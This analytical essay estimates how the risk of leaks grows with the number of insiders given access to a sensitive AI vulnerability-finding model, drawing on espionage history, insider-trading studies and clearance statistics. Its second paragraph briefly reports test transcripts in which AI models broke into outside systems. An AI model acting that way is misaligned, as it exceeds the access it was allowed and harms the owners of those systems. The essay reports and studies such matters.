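The answers matter a great deal with a model like Mythos. By early June, the first 50 or so partners had used it to find more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. That averages about 200 per partner over roughly eight weeks, or 50 every two weeks, which is how long the forum reportedly had access before Bloomberg's story. The partners had large budgets and could search their own private code, so outsiders would probably have found fewer. But an attacker can use a flaw until someone fixes it, and the security researcher Patrick Garrity said that less than 1 percent of the flaws had been fixed by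 September. If the forum's members had collected flaws to attack people with, they could still have used most of them after losing access in late April.

Detection depends on whether anyone reads the records. Anthropic had transcripts of the tests in which its models broke into outside systems, but it began reviewing them only on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a letter from US Representative Greg Casar (2026). Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts the first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a further scan of about 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious. Anthropic could find the January break-in seven months later because it had kept the transcripts, whereas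 the default rule for Mythos customers would have given it 30 days.

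## How should leak risk rise with the number of insiders, in theory?

The security executive who thought each addition to Project Glasswing made a leak more likely did not say by how much. We can estimate this with a simple probability model if we know roughly how often insiders leak.

### The simplest model

Suppose *N* people know a secret and each leaks it independently at a constant rate of *p* per year. When *p* is small, it is almost exactly the chance that a given insider leaks within a year.

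One insider stays silent for *t* years with probability e^(−pt), where e is about 2.718. The chance that all *N* stay silent is that number multiplied by itself *N* times, or e^(−pNt). The chance of at least one leak is whatever remains:

L = 1 − e^(−pNt)

The expected number of leaks is *pNt*. When this number is well below one, the risk is nearly equal to it, so doubling the number of insiders nearly doubles the risk. When it is large, a leak is already likely, and more insiders can't raise the risk much further. The table shows the risk over one year.

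| *p* | 1,000 insiders | 2,000 insiders | 10,000 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000004 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 4% |
| 0.0001 | 10% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 63% | 86% | over 99.9% |

Newcomers still add risk as the chance of a leak levels off. In the bottom row, going from 1,000 to 2,000 people raises the chance of at least one leak by only about a third but doubles the expected number of leaks from one to two.

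We can also calculate the effect of an expansion from the current risk alone. If the risk is *L* and the group grows to *k* times its size, the new risk is 1 − (1 − L)^k. Anthropic's proposal to go from about 50 organizations to 120 would have made the group 2.4 times as large. A 1 percent chance of a leak in a year would have risen to 2.4 percent, and a 50 percent chance to 81 percent. Both calculations assume that the new organizations are as careful as the old ones.

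### Grimes's three cases

The best-known estimate of *p* comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) asked how long NASA could have hidden a faked moon landing, or how long drug companies could have hidden a cure for cancer. He estimated *p* from three real secrets that had been exposed. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed its internet surveillance program PRISM in 2013. Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis. Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic testing at the FBI.

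| Secret | People (*N*) | Years until exposure (*t*) | Estimated *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0000041 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0000042 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50 percent chance of being exposed by the time it came out, and solved for the lowest leak rate, *p*, that fits. He used the lowest of the three results, about four leaks per million people per year. At that rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with less than a 5 percent chance of exposure.

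He chose a low figure on purpose, because if even extremely discreet conspirators would have exposed a faked moon landing, less discreet ones would have too. But someone who used that figure to decide how many people to trust with a secret would underestimate the risk of a leak.

The highest estimate is 60 times the lowest. For 1,000 insiders over one year, the risk ranges from 0.4 percent to 22 percent. Readers complained on the journal's website that nobody could get a general value from three such different numbers. The paper's editor replied that three estimates were better than none. That is a fair reason to use them as a range, but a poor reason to pick one of them.

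The headcounts are also guesses. For PRISM, Grimes used the NSA's entire staff. In *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, Robbins (2017) objects that this includes the janitors, and that the real number could have been in the hundreds or even tens. If 300 people knew, *p* would be 100 times higher. For Tuskegee, Grimes used the current number of Public Health Service officers. For the FBI, he used its modern forensic staff, although only 28 agents did the hair analysis at the center of the scandal. He acknowledges that these numbers are probably too high, which again lowers *p*.

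### What counts as exposure

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues against the assumption that any leak ends a secret. In 2006, AT&T technician Mark Klein said that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also disclosed information about the agency's surveillance. Little changed until Snowden produced documents. Similarly, Buxtun tried several times to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded.

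If Hagen is right, Grimes measured how often insiders convince the public, which happens less often than leaking. Leaked technology can be useful without convincing the public. Engineers at a foreign weapons laboratory can check for themselves whether a design is real, and people who downloaded LLaMA could run it. We should therefore expect technology to leak in a useful form more often than Grimes's numbers suggest.

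Hagen also argues that the Tuskegee secret lasted 40 years rather than 25. Grimes counted from 1947, reasoning that the study became unethical once doctors knew penicillin cured syphilis, but the researchers had been deceiving the men since 1932. Using 40 years lowers *p* to about 0.0000026, a small change compared with the uncertainty about headcounts. The researchers also published their results in medical journals throughout the study, so it is debatable whether it was a secret at all.

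Hagen still accepts that a larger conspiracy is more likely to come out, all else being equal, but he argues that compartmentalization, the people involved and the plausibility of a denial can matter as much as size.

### Two errors in the formula

Grimes's paper also contained a mathematical mistake about groups of insiders that shrink over time. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that some of his curves showed the chance that a secret had already leaked falling as conspirators died. This is impossible, because a leaked secret can't become secret again. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) instead adds up the risk over time as the number of insiders changes. The correction did not affect his main results, which assumed a constant number.

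It left a second problem in place. Grimes calculates 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is the chance of at least one leak in a year, and then uses it as the average number of leaks per year. The two are nearly equal when leaks are rare, but using a probability caps the average at one leak per year. His formula therefore never gives a first-year risk above 63 percent, even if everyone on Earth knows the secret, and never gives a 95 percent risk in less than three years.

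This explains why his results for very large conspiracies are so similar. He found that a conspiracy of 411,000 NASA employees would reach a 95 percent risk of a leak in 3.7 years, and one of 714,000 drug company employees in 3.2 years. The simple model gives 1.8 years and 1.0 year.

Grimes restated the model with a weekly leak rate in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021). He calculated that if about 2.1 million telecom workers were hiding a link between 5G and COVID-19, they would have a 50 percent chance of exposure within 5 weeks. His 2016 formula would have given about 36 weeks. Both versions assume workers are equally likely to leak, but the limit of one leak per year has become a limit of one leak per week. The simple model gives about four weeks with either unit. At Grimes's low *p*, the error caused by the limit hardly matters for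 a group of a few thousand people.

In the 2021 paper, Grimes also answers the objection that most employees might not know the secret. He argues that compartmentalization can't protect a medical fraud, because scientists outside the compartment test one another's claims. That is a good argument for public science, but it doesn't apply to weapon designs or model weights, which outsiders never get to examine.

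### The secrets that nobody exposed

Grimes's sample contains only secrets that came out. This is *survivorship bias* in reverse, because the data leave out the secrets that were kept.

If 100 projects each have 1,000 insiders who must keep a secret for ten years, and the true *p* is 0.00001, about ten projects will leak, on average around halfway through. A researcher who studies only those ten, and assumes as Grimes did that each had a 50 percent chance of leaking by the time it did, will estimate *p* at about 0.00014, or 14 times the true value. The estimate is too high because it leaves out the 90 projects that kept their secrets. Dividing the number of leaks by the total years that insiders spent keeping secrets, across all 100 projects, would give roughly the right answer.

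In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Ross (2022) argues that we can't correct for conspiracies that remain hidden, since nobody can count them and they may have had stricter discipline or chosen their members better. The problem is somewhat smaller for technology, because outsiders often know that a secret exists and who holds it, even if they don't know its contents. Governments also eventually declassify old projects, including ones that never leaked.

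But a project that seems to have kept its secret may have lost it to a spy nobody caught. Oscar Seborer was not publicly identified as a spy until more than 70 years after he worked at Los Alamos. We can't assume that the error from undetected spying, which makes *p* look too low, cancels out the error from sampling famous leaks, which makes it look too high.

### A rate for Los Alamos

Los Alamos had four known spies. If about 4,000 people worked there for two years, the rate was 4 ÷ 8,000, or 0.0005 per person per year. This is about 120 times Grimes's lowest figure and twice his highest. It is also high for a place where censors read the mail and guards controlled the gates.

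The true rate could be higher still. The laboratory's workforce reached 4,000 only near the end of the war. The *Manhattan District History* puts the whole town, including families, at 5,675 people at the end of 1944 and an estimated 8,200 in 1945, so the workforce was presumably growing quickly too. If it averaged 2,500 over the two years, the rate would be 0.0008. There may also have been unidentified spies.

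On the other hand, historians pay attention to Los Alamos partly because it had spies. Across the Manhattan Project, ten spies among 125,000 people over two years would give a rate of only 0.00004 per person per year. That figure is too low for a laboratory, because most of those people knew almost nothing worth stealing, but it shows how much the answer depends on whom we count. Even if the headcount were exact, four spies is such a small number that the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.00014 to 0.0013.

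At a rate of 0.0005 per person per year, the chance of at least one spy among 4,000 people over two years is 98 percent. Halving the laboratory's staff would have lowered it only to 86 percent. Edward Wilder, a naval officer who made explosives there, recalled hearing that the original plan was to lock up 300 of the best scientists, engineers and technicians and tell them to build the bomb. With 300 people the risk would have been 26 percent, though they would probably not have finished the bomb before the war ended. To get the risk down to 10 percent, Groves would have had to limit the staff to about 105.

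### Bletchley Park

Bletchley Park, the center of British codebreaking in the Second World War, seems at first to contradict the Los Alamos figure. By early 1945 about 9,000 people worked there and at its outstations. Germany never learned that Britain was reading its Enigma messages, and kept using the machines until the end of the war. The British public heard little about the codebreaking until 1974, when a former intelligence officer, F. W. Winterbotham, published *The Ultra Secret*.

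Suppose the staff averaged 4,000 over five years, or 20,000 person-years. That is a rough guess, because the staff grew enormously during the war. We would expect ten leaks to Germany at the Los Alamos rate, and the chance of no leaks would be about 1 in 22,000. At Grimes's lowest rate, that chance would be 92 percent.

Just as strikingly, some 9,000 people kept quiet for 29 years after the war, or roughly 250,000 person-years, allowing for some deaths. At the Los Alamos rate, the expected number of leaks to the public would be about 125. At Grimes's lowest rate, it would be one, with about a 36 percent chance of none.

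But secrets did leak from Bletchley to the Soviet Union. John Cairncross, who had earlier passed on British atomic reports, moved to Bletchley in 1942 and gave Moscow decoded German messages. One known spy in 20,000 person-years is a rate of 0.00005 per person-year, a tenth of the rate at Los Alamos.

A single value of *p* can't fit all these results, but the model works reasonably well if *p* differs for each possible recipient. Hardly anyone at Bletchley wanted Germany to win, and many had relatives who would have been in danger if it had learned the secret. The Soviet Union was an ally, and Cairncross sympathized with it. After the war, staff had little to gain from telling the public and risked prosecution if they did. Most also knew only a small part of the work, so the number who could have revealed the main secret was well below 9,000.

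Bletchley isn't a fairer sample than Los Alamos, because it is famous for its silence. The two figures for leaks to Moscow, 0.00005 and 0.0005, are more useful as a rough range for wartime secrets that attracted Soviet sympathizers than as general estimates of how often people leak.

### When insiders differ

The simple model gives everyone the same *p*. If people differ, we replace *pN* with the sum of their individual rates. Suppose 1,000 insiders each have a rate of *p*, and 100 newcomers join with ten times that rate. The original group contributes 1,000*p* and the newcomers another 1,000*p*. The number of insiders has grown by 10 percent, but the expected number of leaks has doubled, and so has the risk if it was small. If the newcomers instead had a tenth of the original rate, they would add only 1 percent to the expected number of leaks.

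Differences between people also affect how risk changes over time. Ross points out that a person who has kept a secret for years is likely to go on keeping it. The insiders most prone to leaking tend to do so early, which leaves a more reliable group behind. Newcomers have not gone through this selection, so an owner who recruits them from the same pool, with the same vetting, should expect them to leak more often at first than the veterans do.

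### When insiders share a motive

The model also assumes that each person decides independently whether to leak. But at Los Alamos, all the known spies spied for the same country, and Greenglass became a spy through his wife and brother-in-law. Influence can also prevent leaks. In Ross's example, the leaders of a conspiracy threaten the other members, so everyone keeps quiet.

Shared motives make leaks cluster. Suppose 1,000 insiders produce an average of one leak a year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one leak in a given year is 63 percent. Suppose instead that nobody leaks in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth an unpopular war or a scandal makes each person ten times as likely to leak as in the first case. The average is still one leak a year, but the chance of any leak in a given year is only 10 percent. Doubling the number of insiders barely changes that chance,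 because 1,000 people are already almost certain to produce a leak in a bad year.

In that situation, bringing in a new group raises the risk more than adding people to an existing one. If a second group has an independent 10 percent chance of a bad year, the total risk rises from 10 to 19 percent, even if the group is small. An ally whose citizens have different loyalties might add risk in this way. But if the same event would anger both groups, the second adds much less.

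### When growth changes behavior

So far, *p* has stayed the same as the circle grows, but it could easily rise. An owner who has to clear many people quickly may check each one less carefully, or rely on someone else's checks, as Groves did with the British. For illustration, doubling the circle multiplies the expected leaks by 2.8 if *p* rises in proportion to the square root of *N*, and by four if it rises in proportion to *N* itself. But *p* could also fall if a larger program can afford a proper security staff.

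Deterrence may also weaken as the number of insiders grows. If only five people know a secret, a leaker can expect investigators to question all of them, but a leaker among 5,000 has a much better chance of staying anonymous. The FBI identified Fuchs quickly because few senior scientists fit the clues in the Soviet cables. Owners can partly make up for this by watermarking each copy, which works with any number of insiders. Watermarking won't deter someone who expects to be out of reach, as Khan was once he had returned to Pakistan. It also works poorly if the recipient keeps the material hidden, because the owner then has no leaked copy to examine.

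### When one source is enough

For model weights, usually only the chance of at least one leak matters, because a second copy gives an adversary nothing new. For knowledge, the number of leaks also matters, because a recipient with several sources can check them against one another, as the Soviets could with their spies at Los Alamos.

An owner can sometimes split a secret so that an adversary needs more than one source. Suppose a secret has a 10 percent chance of leaking in a year. If the owner divides it perfectly into two halves, both of which an adversary needs, and gives each half to half of the insiders, the risk falls to about 0.26 percent. Doubling the number of insiders then roughly quadruples the risk, to about 1 percent, because each half becomes about twice as likely to leak. This protection disappears if even a few unreliable people need to see both halves.

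All these calculations assume that insiders start the leaks, but an intelligence service may also approach insiders to recruit them. If it has time to approach only 20 people and can't tell which insiders might agree, its chance of success is about the same whether there are 1,000 insiders or 10,000. If it can choose its target well, the risk depends less on the number of insiders than on how easy the most vulnerable one is to recruit.

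## What do the data say about numbers and leaks?

If insiders leak rarely and independently, doubling their number should roughly double the expected number of leaks. To check this, researchers need many similar secrets, a count of the people who knew each one, and a way to detect leaks that never made the news. Spy cases rarely provide all three, but corporate takeovers nearly do.

### Takeover bids as a test

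A firm that wants to buy a publicly traded company usually offers more than the current share price. Anyone who learns of the bid early can buy shares and sell them at a profit once the news is out. This is illegal in the United States, but economists can look for it without waiting for a conviction, because heavy buying shows up in public prices.

In *More insiders, more insider trading*, Acharya and Johnson (2010) examined 178 bids for American companies from 2000 to 2006 by private-equity firms, which buy companies with investors' money and a lot of borrowed money. As deals grew, these firms increasingly teamed up with one another and borrowed from larger groups of lenders, so more people knew about each bid. John Coffee, a securities law expert at Columbia University, said in 2007 that Wall Street could keep a secret among "under about 10 people" but that he wasn't sure about much larger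 groups.

Acharya and Johnson used three months of daily data to estimate how each company's shares normally behaved, then measured how far returns and trading volume exceeded normal levels in the five trading days before the bid. One version of the measure takes the most unusual day, and another adds up all the days above normal. Both are in standard deviations, a unit based on the usual size of that stock's daily swings. In the week before the bid, nine companies had a daily return more than five standard deviations above normal, while only one did in a comparison week three months earlier.

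They used a commercial database to count the buyers in each bid. There was one buyer in 79 bids, two in 64, and more than two in 35. For lenders, they counted the lead banks, which arrange a loan and would probably have heard about the bid when the buyers asked for money.

They also looked for unusual trading in three other markets. Options give the right to buy shares at a set price and are a cheap way to bet on a rise. Bonds tend to lose value when a buyout loads a company with debt. Credit default swaps, a kind of insurance against a borrower's default, become more expensive for the same reason. The table shows how much trading on the most unusual day changed with each additional participant. By convention, a *t* statistic above about 2 counts as statistically significant.

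| Market | Bids | Participants counted | Change per participant (standard deviations) | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock returns | 178 | Buyers | 0.31 | 2.8 |
| Stock volume | 178 | Buyers | 0.44 | 3.0 |
| Options volume | 83 | Buyers | 0.33 | 1.8 |
| Bond returns | 34 | Banks financing the buyout | 0.14 | 2.4 |
| Credit default swaps | 22 | Banks financing the buyout | 0.53 | 4.3 |

A typical target's shares moved by about 2.7 percent a day, so an additional buyer was associated with a best-day return about 0.8 percentage points higher. This effect is modest for one bid, since the best of five ordinary days would be about 1.2 standard deviations above average by chance alone. But it is an average over many bids, most of which may not have leaked.

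The number of buyers mostly predicted unusual trading in stocks and options, while the number of lenders predicted it in bonds and credit default swaps. This pattern makes the result more convincing, because if large deals simply attracted more gossip, we would expect the number of lenders to predict unusual stock trading too, and it didn't. People seem to have traded, or tipped off others who traded, in the markets they knew. In an earlier study of credit default swaps, the same two economists also found that information leaked more when a company borrowed from more banks.

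### What the buyout study can't show

The number of participants is only a rough guide to the number of insiders. *More Insiders, More Insider Trading* (2009), a working-paper version of the study, points out that each provider of finance brings in dozens of other people, including lawyers, accountants, friends and family. A 2007 bid for the energy company TXU involved 7 investment banks and 12 law firms. A second buyer might therefore add five insiders or fifty, so we can't calculate a per-person leak rate from the results.

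Deals with more participants were also larger. The median target was worth $351 million when there was one buyer and $1.1 billion when there were more than two. A larger company has more executives and advisers of its own who might talk. The effect of additional buyers persisted after Acharya and Johnson accounted for company size, the bid premium, how easily the shares traded and several other factors, and also when they allowed for differences between years. But they did not control for how long the negotiations lasted. A bid with several buyers may take longer to arrange, which gives each insider more time to leak.

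Some of the unusual trading may have been legal. Bidders sometimes buy a small stake before they announce an offer, and a group of bidders might buy more in total than a single bidder would. Speculators may also have guessed correctly from public information.

The stock market result is weaker for the 97 companies whose shares had no traded options. In one version of the test, the effect of an additional buyer on returns fell from 0.34 to 0.23 standard deviations and was no longer significant. The effect on volume barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.38, but it also lost significance because the sample was smaller. Acharya and Johnson think the stock market may partly have reflected insider trading in options. That matters to a regulator deciding which market to watch, but information would have leaked either way.

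The credit results are the least secure. The result for credit default swaps is based on 22 bids, nearly all from 2006, and it disappears if the count includes all of the target's lead banks instead of only those that financed the buyout.

The study also can't show the shape of the relationship. It fits a straight line, which assumes that a fifth buyer adds as much as a second, and too few bids had five buyers to test this. A 1981 study of mergers warns that the chance of a leak "increases geometrically" with each person let in, but the buyout data neither support nor refute that.

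If leaks were as common as people thought at the time, the chance of at least one leak could not have kept rising in proportion to the number of insiders. A *Financial Times* analysis that Acharya and Johnson cite found suspicious trading before 49 percent of North American deals between 2003 and 2007. If all those deals had leaked, doubling the number of insiders would have raised the share of deals that leaked to about 74 percent under the simple model.

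### Should enforcement tighten as insiders multiply?

Acharya and Johnson also consider how a sensible regulator would deal with large groups of insiders. If regulators investigate whenever trading before a bid exceeds a fixed volume *V*, and always catch the culprits, then *N* insiders can each safely buy *V/N* shares, so total insider trading does not depend on *N*.

In their full model, ordinary investors' trading fluctuates, so insiders can't be sure of staying below the limit. The regulator can't afford to investigate everything, and investigations cost more when there are more insiders. Anyone caught loses the profit and pays a fixed penalty. An insider who buys more shares makes an investigation more likely for everyone, but considers only his own risk. So when the regulator relaxes the limit, a large group increases its trading more than a single insider would.

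However, a large group is easier to deter completely, because its members have to share whatever profit fits under the limit. Suppose the limit leaves room for $1 million of profit and each insider expects punishment to cost $200,000 on average. Two insiders would trade because each could make $500,000, but ten would not because each could make only $100,000. A regulator with too little money to stop all insider trading should therefore be strictest on deals with many insiders and tolerate some trading when there is only one.

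Acharya and Johnson found that suspicious trading rose with the number of participants. They favor the explanation that enforcement had not adapted to larger groups, and that each insider saw the same risk of punishment regardless of how many others there were. They acknowledge that a single insider may instead have too little money or appetite for risk to exploit a secret fully, which leaves profit for others.

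The owner of a sensitive technology can apply only part of this. It makes sense to spend more on reviewing access records as more people gain access, because otherwise each insider's chance of being caught will fall. But the model's strict limit depends on insiders competing for one pool of profit. A spy who believes in a cause loses little if a colleague is also spying, and when AI model weights leak, the first copy causes nearly all the damage.

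### Millions of clearances, a few hundred spies

The US government provides a much larger dataset, since it counts both the people it trusts with secrets and the Americans it catches spying. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the Defense Department, compiles 209 known cases from public sources. They include failed attempts, leaks to the press, some export violations, and cases in which the person defected or died before trial.

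Sixty-two of the 209 had no security clearance when they began spying. Many of them worked with someone who had one. Gwendolyn Myers, for example, spied for Cuba for 30 years with her husband, a State Department analyst. To calculate a rate per insider, we should count only people who held clearances. Fifty of them began spying in the 1980s, and 37 began between 1990 and 2015.

The number of people with clearances is less certain, especially for the earlier period. Congress's auditing office, GAO (1985), put it at about 4.3 million in March 1985, excluding the CIA and the National Security Agency. GAO's *Information and Personnel Security* gives 3.7 million for the end of that year and 3.2 million for the end of 1987, and attributes the fall between those dates mainly to a Defense Department program to cut clearances. The total was again about 3.2 million in 1993, according to *Personnel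 Security*, part of the Moynihan Commission's review of government secrecy. It then grew to 4.9 million by October 2012, according to FAS's *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*. *Tackling the Security Clearance Backlog* (Aftergood 2018) reports that it peaked at 5.1 million about a year later and fell to just over 4 million by 2016.

If we assume an average of 3.7 million people in the 1980s and 4 million from 1990 to 2015, the rates are:

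| Period | Known offenders with clearances | Person-years | Rate per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1989 | 50 | 37 million | 1.4 |
| 1990–2015 | 37 | 104 million | 0.4 |

An independent count gives a similar result. GAO's *Inadequate Personnel Security Investigations Pose National Security Risks* (1999) reports that courts convicted 80 clearance holders of espionage between 1982 and September 1999. An average of 3.5 million people held clearances, so the rate was about 1.3 convictions per million per year.

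These rates are even lower than Grimes's lowest estimate of about four per million. The rate at Los Alamos was several hundred times higher than these rates. At the 1980s rate, a group of 1,000 cleared people would have about a 1.3 percent chance of producing a known spy in ten years.

### Why the true rate is higher

The rates are lower bounds because we can count only known cases. The count leaves out spies whose cases are still classified, spies the government identified but chose not to prosecute, and spies nobody has found (Herbig and Wiskoff, *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, 2002). Marta Velazquez, a lawyer who worked for several federal agencies, began spying for Cuba in 1983, but the public learned of it only in 2013. More recent spies have had less time to be exposed, so the count for 1990 to 2015 will probably grow.

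Defense Department officials told GAO that they had detected "hundreds of other potential instances" of espionage that did not end in a conviction. If 300 of those were real, the rate for 1982 to 1999 would be about 6 per million instead of 1.3. No one knows how many more spies went undetected.

The number of people is also too high for some purposes. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) counts 4.24 million people eligible for classified information but only 2.95 million who had access to it. A rate based on the smaller number would be about 44 percent higher. Many of those 2.95 million probably see little that a foreign government would want.

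The data also include people who tried to spy and failed, so the rate of successful leaks is lower. Herbig and Wiskoff found that, of the 65 people then known to have begun spying in the 1980s, authorities intercepted 29 before they passed on anything. If the same share applies to those with clearances, the known rate of successful leaks in that decade was about 0.7 per million.

### Did more clearances mean more spies?

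The number of known spies did not rise and fall with the number of clearances. At the 1980s rate, there would be about 140 known spies who held clearances and began spying between 1990 and 2015. There are 37, although the cleared population was slightly larger on average than in the 1980s.

Numbers may still matter, because much else changed. The Soviet Union, the main customer for American secrets, collapsed in 1991. In the 1980s, an unusually large number of young servicemen volunteered to spy for money and were easily caught. The government had also become more willing to put spies on trial in the late 1970s, partly because new laws made it easier to use secret evidence, so the public heard about more of them. The comparison does show that the leak rate per person can change by a factor of nearly four within a generation, even in one country with one system of vetting.

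Some of Herbig's other findings support the idea that risk grows with the number of insiders. About 60 percent of the offenders who began after 1990 volunteered, family or friends recruited about 16 percent, and foreign intelligence services recruited only about a quarter. A foreign service can approach only so many people, however many have access, but each new insider is another possible volunteer. Volunteers may be overrepresented among known cases, though, because recruits seem to be better at avoiding capture. Herbig and Wiskoff found that all but one of the Americans whom foreign services had recruited managed to pass on information.

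Contractors are less overrepresented among recent offenders than Khan and the Mythos leak might suggest. Of the 45 recent offenders who worked as contractors, civil servants or soldiers, 14 (31 percent) were contractors. Contractors held about a quarter of all clearances in 2019. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

It is less clear whether people with more access are more likely to spy. In Herbig's recent group, 26 of the 37 people with clearances held top secret ones. Only a third of cleared people had top secret clearances in 2019, so those who did appear to have spied at nearly five times the rate of other cleared people. That would make sense, since they have more to sell. But GAO reports that only 19 of the 80 convicted spies in its data had top secret access, which is close to the share of Defense Department clearances that were top secret at the time.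 The two sources cover different years, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Vetting in the clearance system can also fall behind. GAO reviewed 530 background investigations for top secret access and found that 92 percent lacked required information in at least one area. About 600,000 people were overdue for a new check, a backlog that would have taken more than four years to clear at the 1998 pace. GAO mostly blamed poor management rather than the size of the system. Better initial checks might not have caught many spies, since very few people seek a clearance intending to spy, according to Herbig and Wiskoff. At least six Americans were already spying when they were rechecked and kept their clearances.

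### One leaker and a quarter of a million cables

Herbig counts Chelsea Manning, who gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 diplomatic cables in 2010, as one of 209 cases, the same as a sailor who tried to sell a single manual. A rate based on the number of leakers therefore doesn't measure how much material each case involved.

Opening the State Department's database to a military network both added readers and let each reader see far more than before. An Army private in Iraq could now browse reports from American embassies around the world.

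Suppose 1,000 analysts share an archive of 250,000 cables, and each can open only the 1 percent that concerns their own region. One leaker can then take at most 2,500 cables, compared with all 250,000 if every analyst can open the whole archive. The chance of a leak is the same in both cases, but the worst possible loss is 100 times larger in the second. Doubling both the number of insiders and the amount each can see roughly quadruples the expected loss.

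Cleared people were supposed to see only what they needed for their work. The Moynihan Commission found in the 1990s that agencies "seldom applied" this rule strictly, except in special programs that kept a list of everyone with access. Lax enforcement was less risky when secrets were on paper, because large stacks of documents are hard to carry out of an office unnoticed. Manning, by contrast, could copy the cables onto a disc.

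An owner can reduce the possible loss without removing anyone's access, for example by limiting how much one person can download in a day. This works well for archives, where most users need only a small part, but badly for model weights, because part of the file is of little use to anyone who needs to run the model.

### Microsoft's early warnings

Since 2008, Microsoft has told selected security companies about flaws in its software shortly before releasing the fixes, through the Microsoft Active Protections Program. Attackers study each fix to work out what was wrong, so the companies need time to update their own products. Like Project Glasswing, the program gives defenders a head start with information that would also help attackers.

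Member firms sign a nondisclosure agreement and may not sell tools for attacking networks. Microsoft publishes the firms' names, but outsiders don't know how many employees at each firm see the warnings.

One leak is well established. In 2012, after sample attack code for a Windows flaw appeared online, Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking the agreement. In 2021, Microsoft investigated whether a member had leaked details of flaws in Exchange, its email server software, before a wave of attacks. Microsoft doesn't seem to have publicly named a culprit.

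The third suspected leak came in the summer of 2025, when hackers broke into dozens of government agencies and companies through a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, according to FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025). Microsoft had notified program members about the flaw on June 24, July 3 and July 7. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro thought the "likeliest scenario" was that someone in the program had used the warnings to build the attack, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. He noted that most of the attack traffic came from China. That is consistent with a leak by a Chinese member, but Chinese hackers could also have found the flaw themselves or learned of it elsewhere.

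Microsoft responded by restricting members in countries that require companies to report software flaws to the government, rather than closing the program or removing all its Chinese members. Those countries would include China, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). The restricted members now get a general written description instead of sample attack code, according to Paganini's *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (2025). Under Microsoft's current rules, they receive it six hours before the repair comes out, while experienced members elsewhere can get more detailed guidance five days ahead.

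A leaked six-hour warning is much less useful to an attacker than a leaked five-day one, and a description is harder to turn into an attack than working code. Microsoft therefore reduced the damage a leak could do while keeping the members. However, the restricted companies' customers may have to wait longer for protection.

A reporting law also changes how risk grows as more companies are admitted. If a law makes every company in a country tell the government what it learns, admitting the first one gives that government the information. Admitting nine more adds little because, although each company's chance of passing on the warning is close to 100 percent, they all pass it to the same government. For this kind of leak, the number of countries with such laws matters more than the number of companies.

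### Do the three sources agree about scaling?

The buyout study is the best evidence that larger groups leak more, because it compares similar secrets over a few years in one country. The clearance data compare different decades and show how much the rate of leaks per person can change. If a group grew by half and nothing else changed, it would produce 50% more leaks. If the rate among clearance holders rose from its recent level to that of the 1980s, leaks would nearly quadruple without any growth in the group.

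Both results are consistent with the simple model, in which the number of leaks depends on headcount and the leak rate per person. But they suggest that an owner who knows only how many people will join can't predict the added risk well.

Microsoft's program has had too few leaks to test the effect of size, but its record raises doubts about whether individuals are always the right unit to count. The program had one established leak in its first 17 years and two suspected ones. If it averaged 80 member companies, the one established leak would amount to about 0.0007 leaks per company per year. Each company would need more than 500 people who saw the warnings to produce that rate if they leaked as rarely as cleared Americans did in the 1980s.

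Because this estimate rests on a single event, the true rate could be several times higher or much lower. Still, companies could plausibly leak more than their headcount suggests. A manager can decide to share a warning with a partner or a government, and employees who would never spy on their own initiative may carry out that decision.

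## How much capability does a leak transfer?

Two leaks of the same size can do very different amounts of harm. A leak helps only a recipient that can use it, and it saves only the time the recipient would have needed to develop the same capability without it. The Soviet atomic bomb shows how hard that time is to estimate, even with seventy years of hindsight.

### How much time did the spies save?

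The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. George Cowan, who helped analyze debris from the test, called the bomb "a carbon copy" of the American plutonium bomb in an interview published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The historian David Holloway thinks it was probably not an exact copy, since those are more expensive to make. But in the museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), he recalls Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, telling him that the Soviets had used the American design because they were under pressure to be quick.

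Historians agree that espionage helped the Soviet bomb program but disagree on how much. An article from the Federation of American Scientists puts the saving at about two years, "according to some estimates". Holloway says only that the Soviets would have gone "more slowly" without the stolen information. Haynes makes the strongest claim, saying in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spies* that the Soviets needed only a fraction of the time, money and manpower that the Americans did.

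Haynes's version is hard to reconcile with the figures. The Soviet crash program took four years, while the American one took less than three. Holloway reports that over 600,000 people were working on the Soviet project in 1951, whereas the Manhattan Project peaked at about 125,000. The comparison isn't exact, because about half of the 600,000 were mining or looking for uranium, and by 1951 the Soviets were building an arsenal rather than a first bomb. But it doesn't suggest that the Soviet project used only a fraction of the American manpower.

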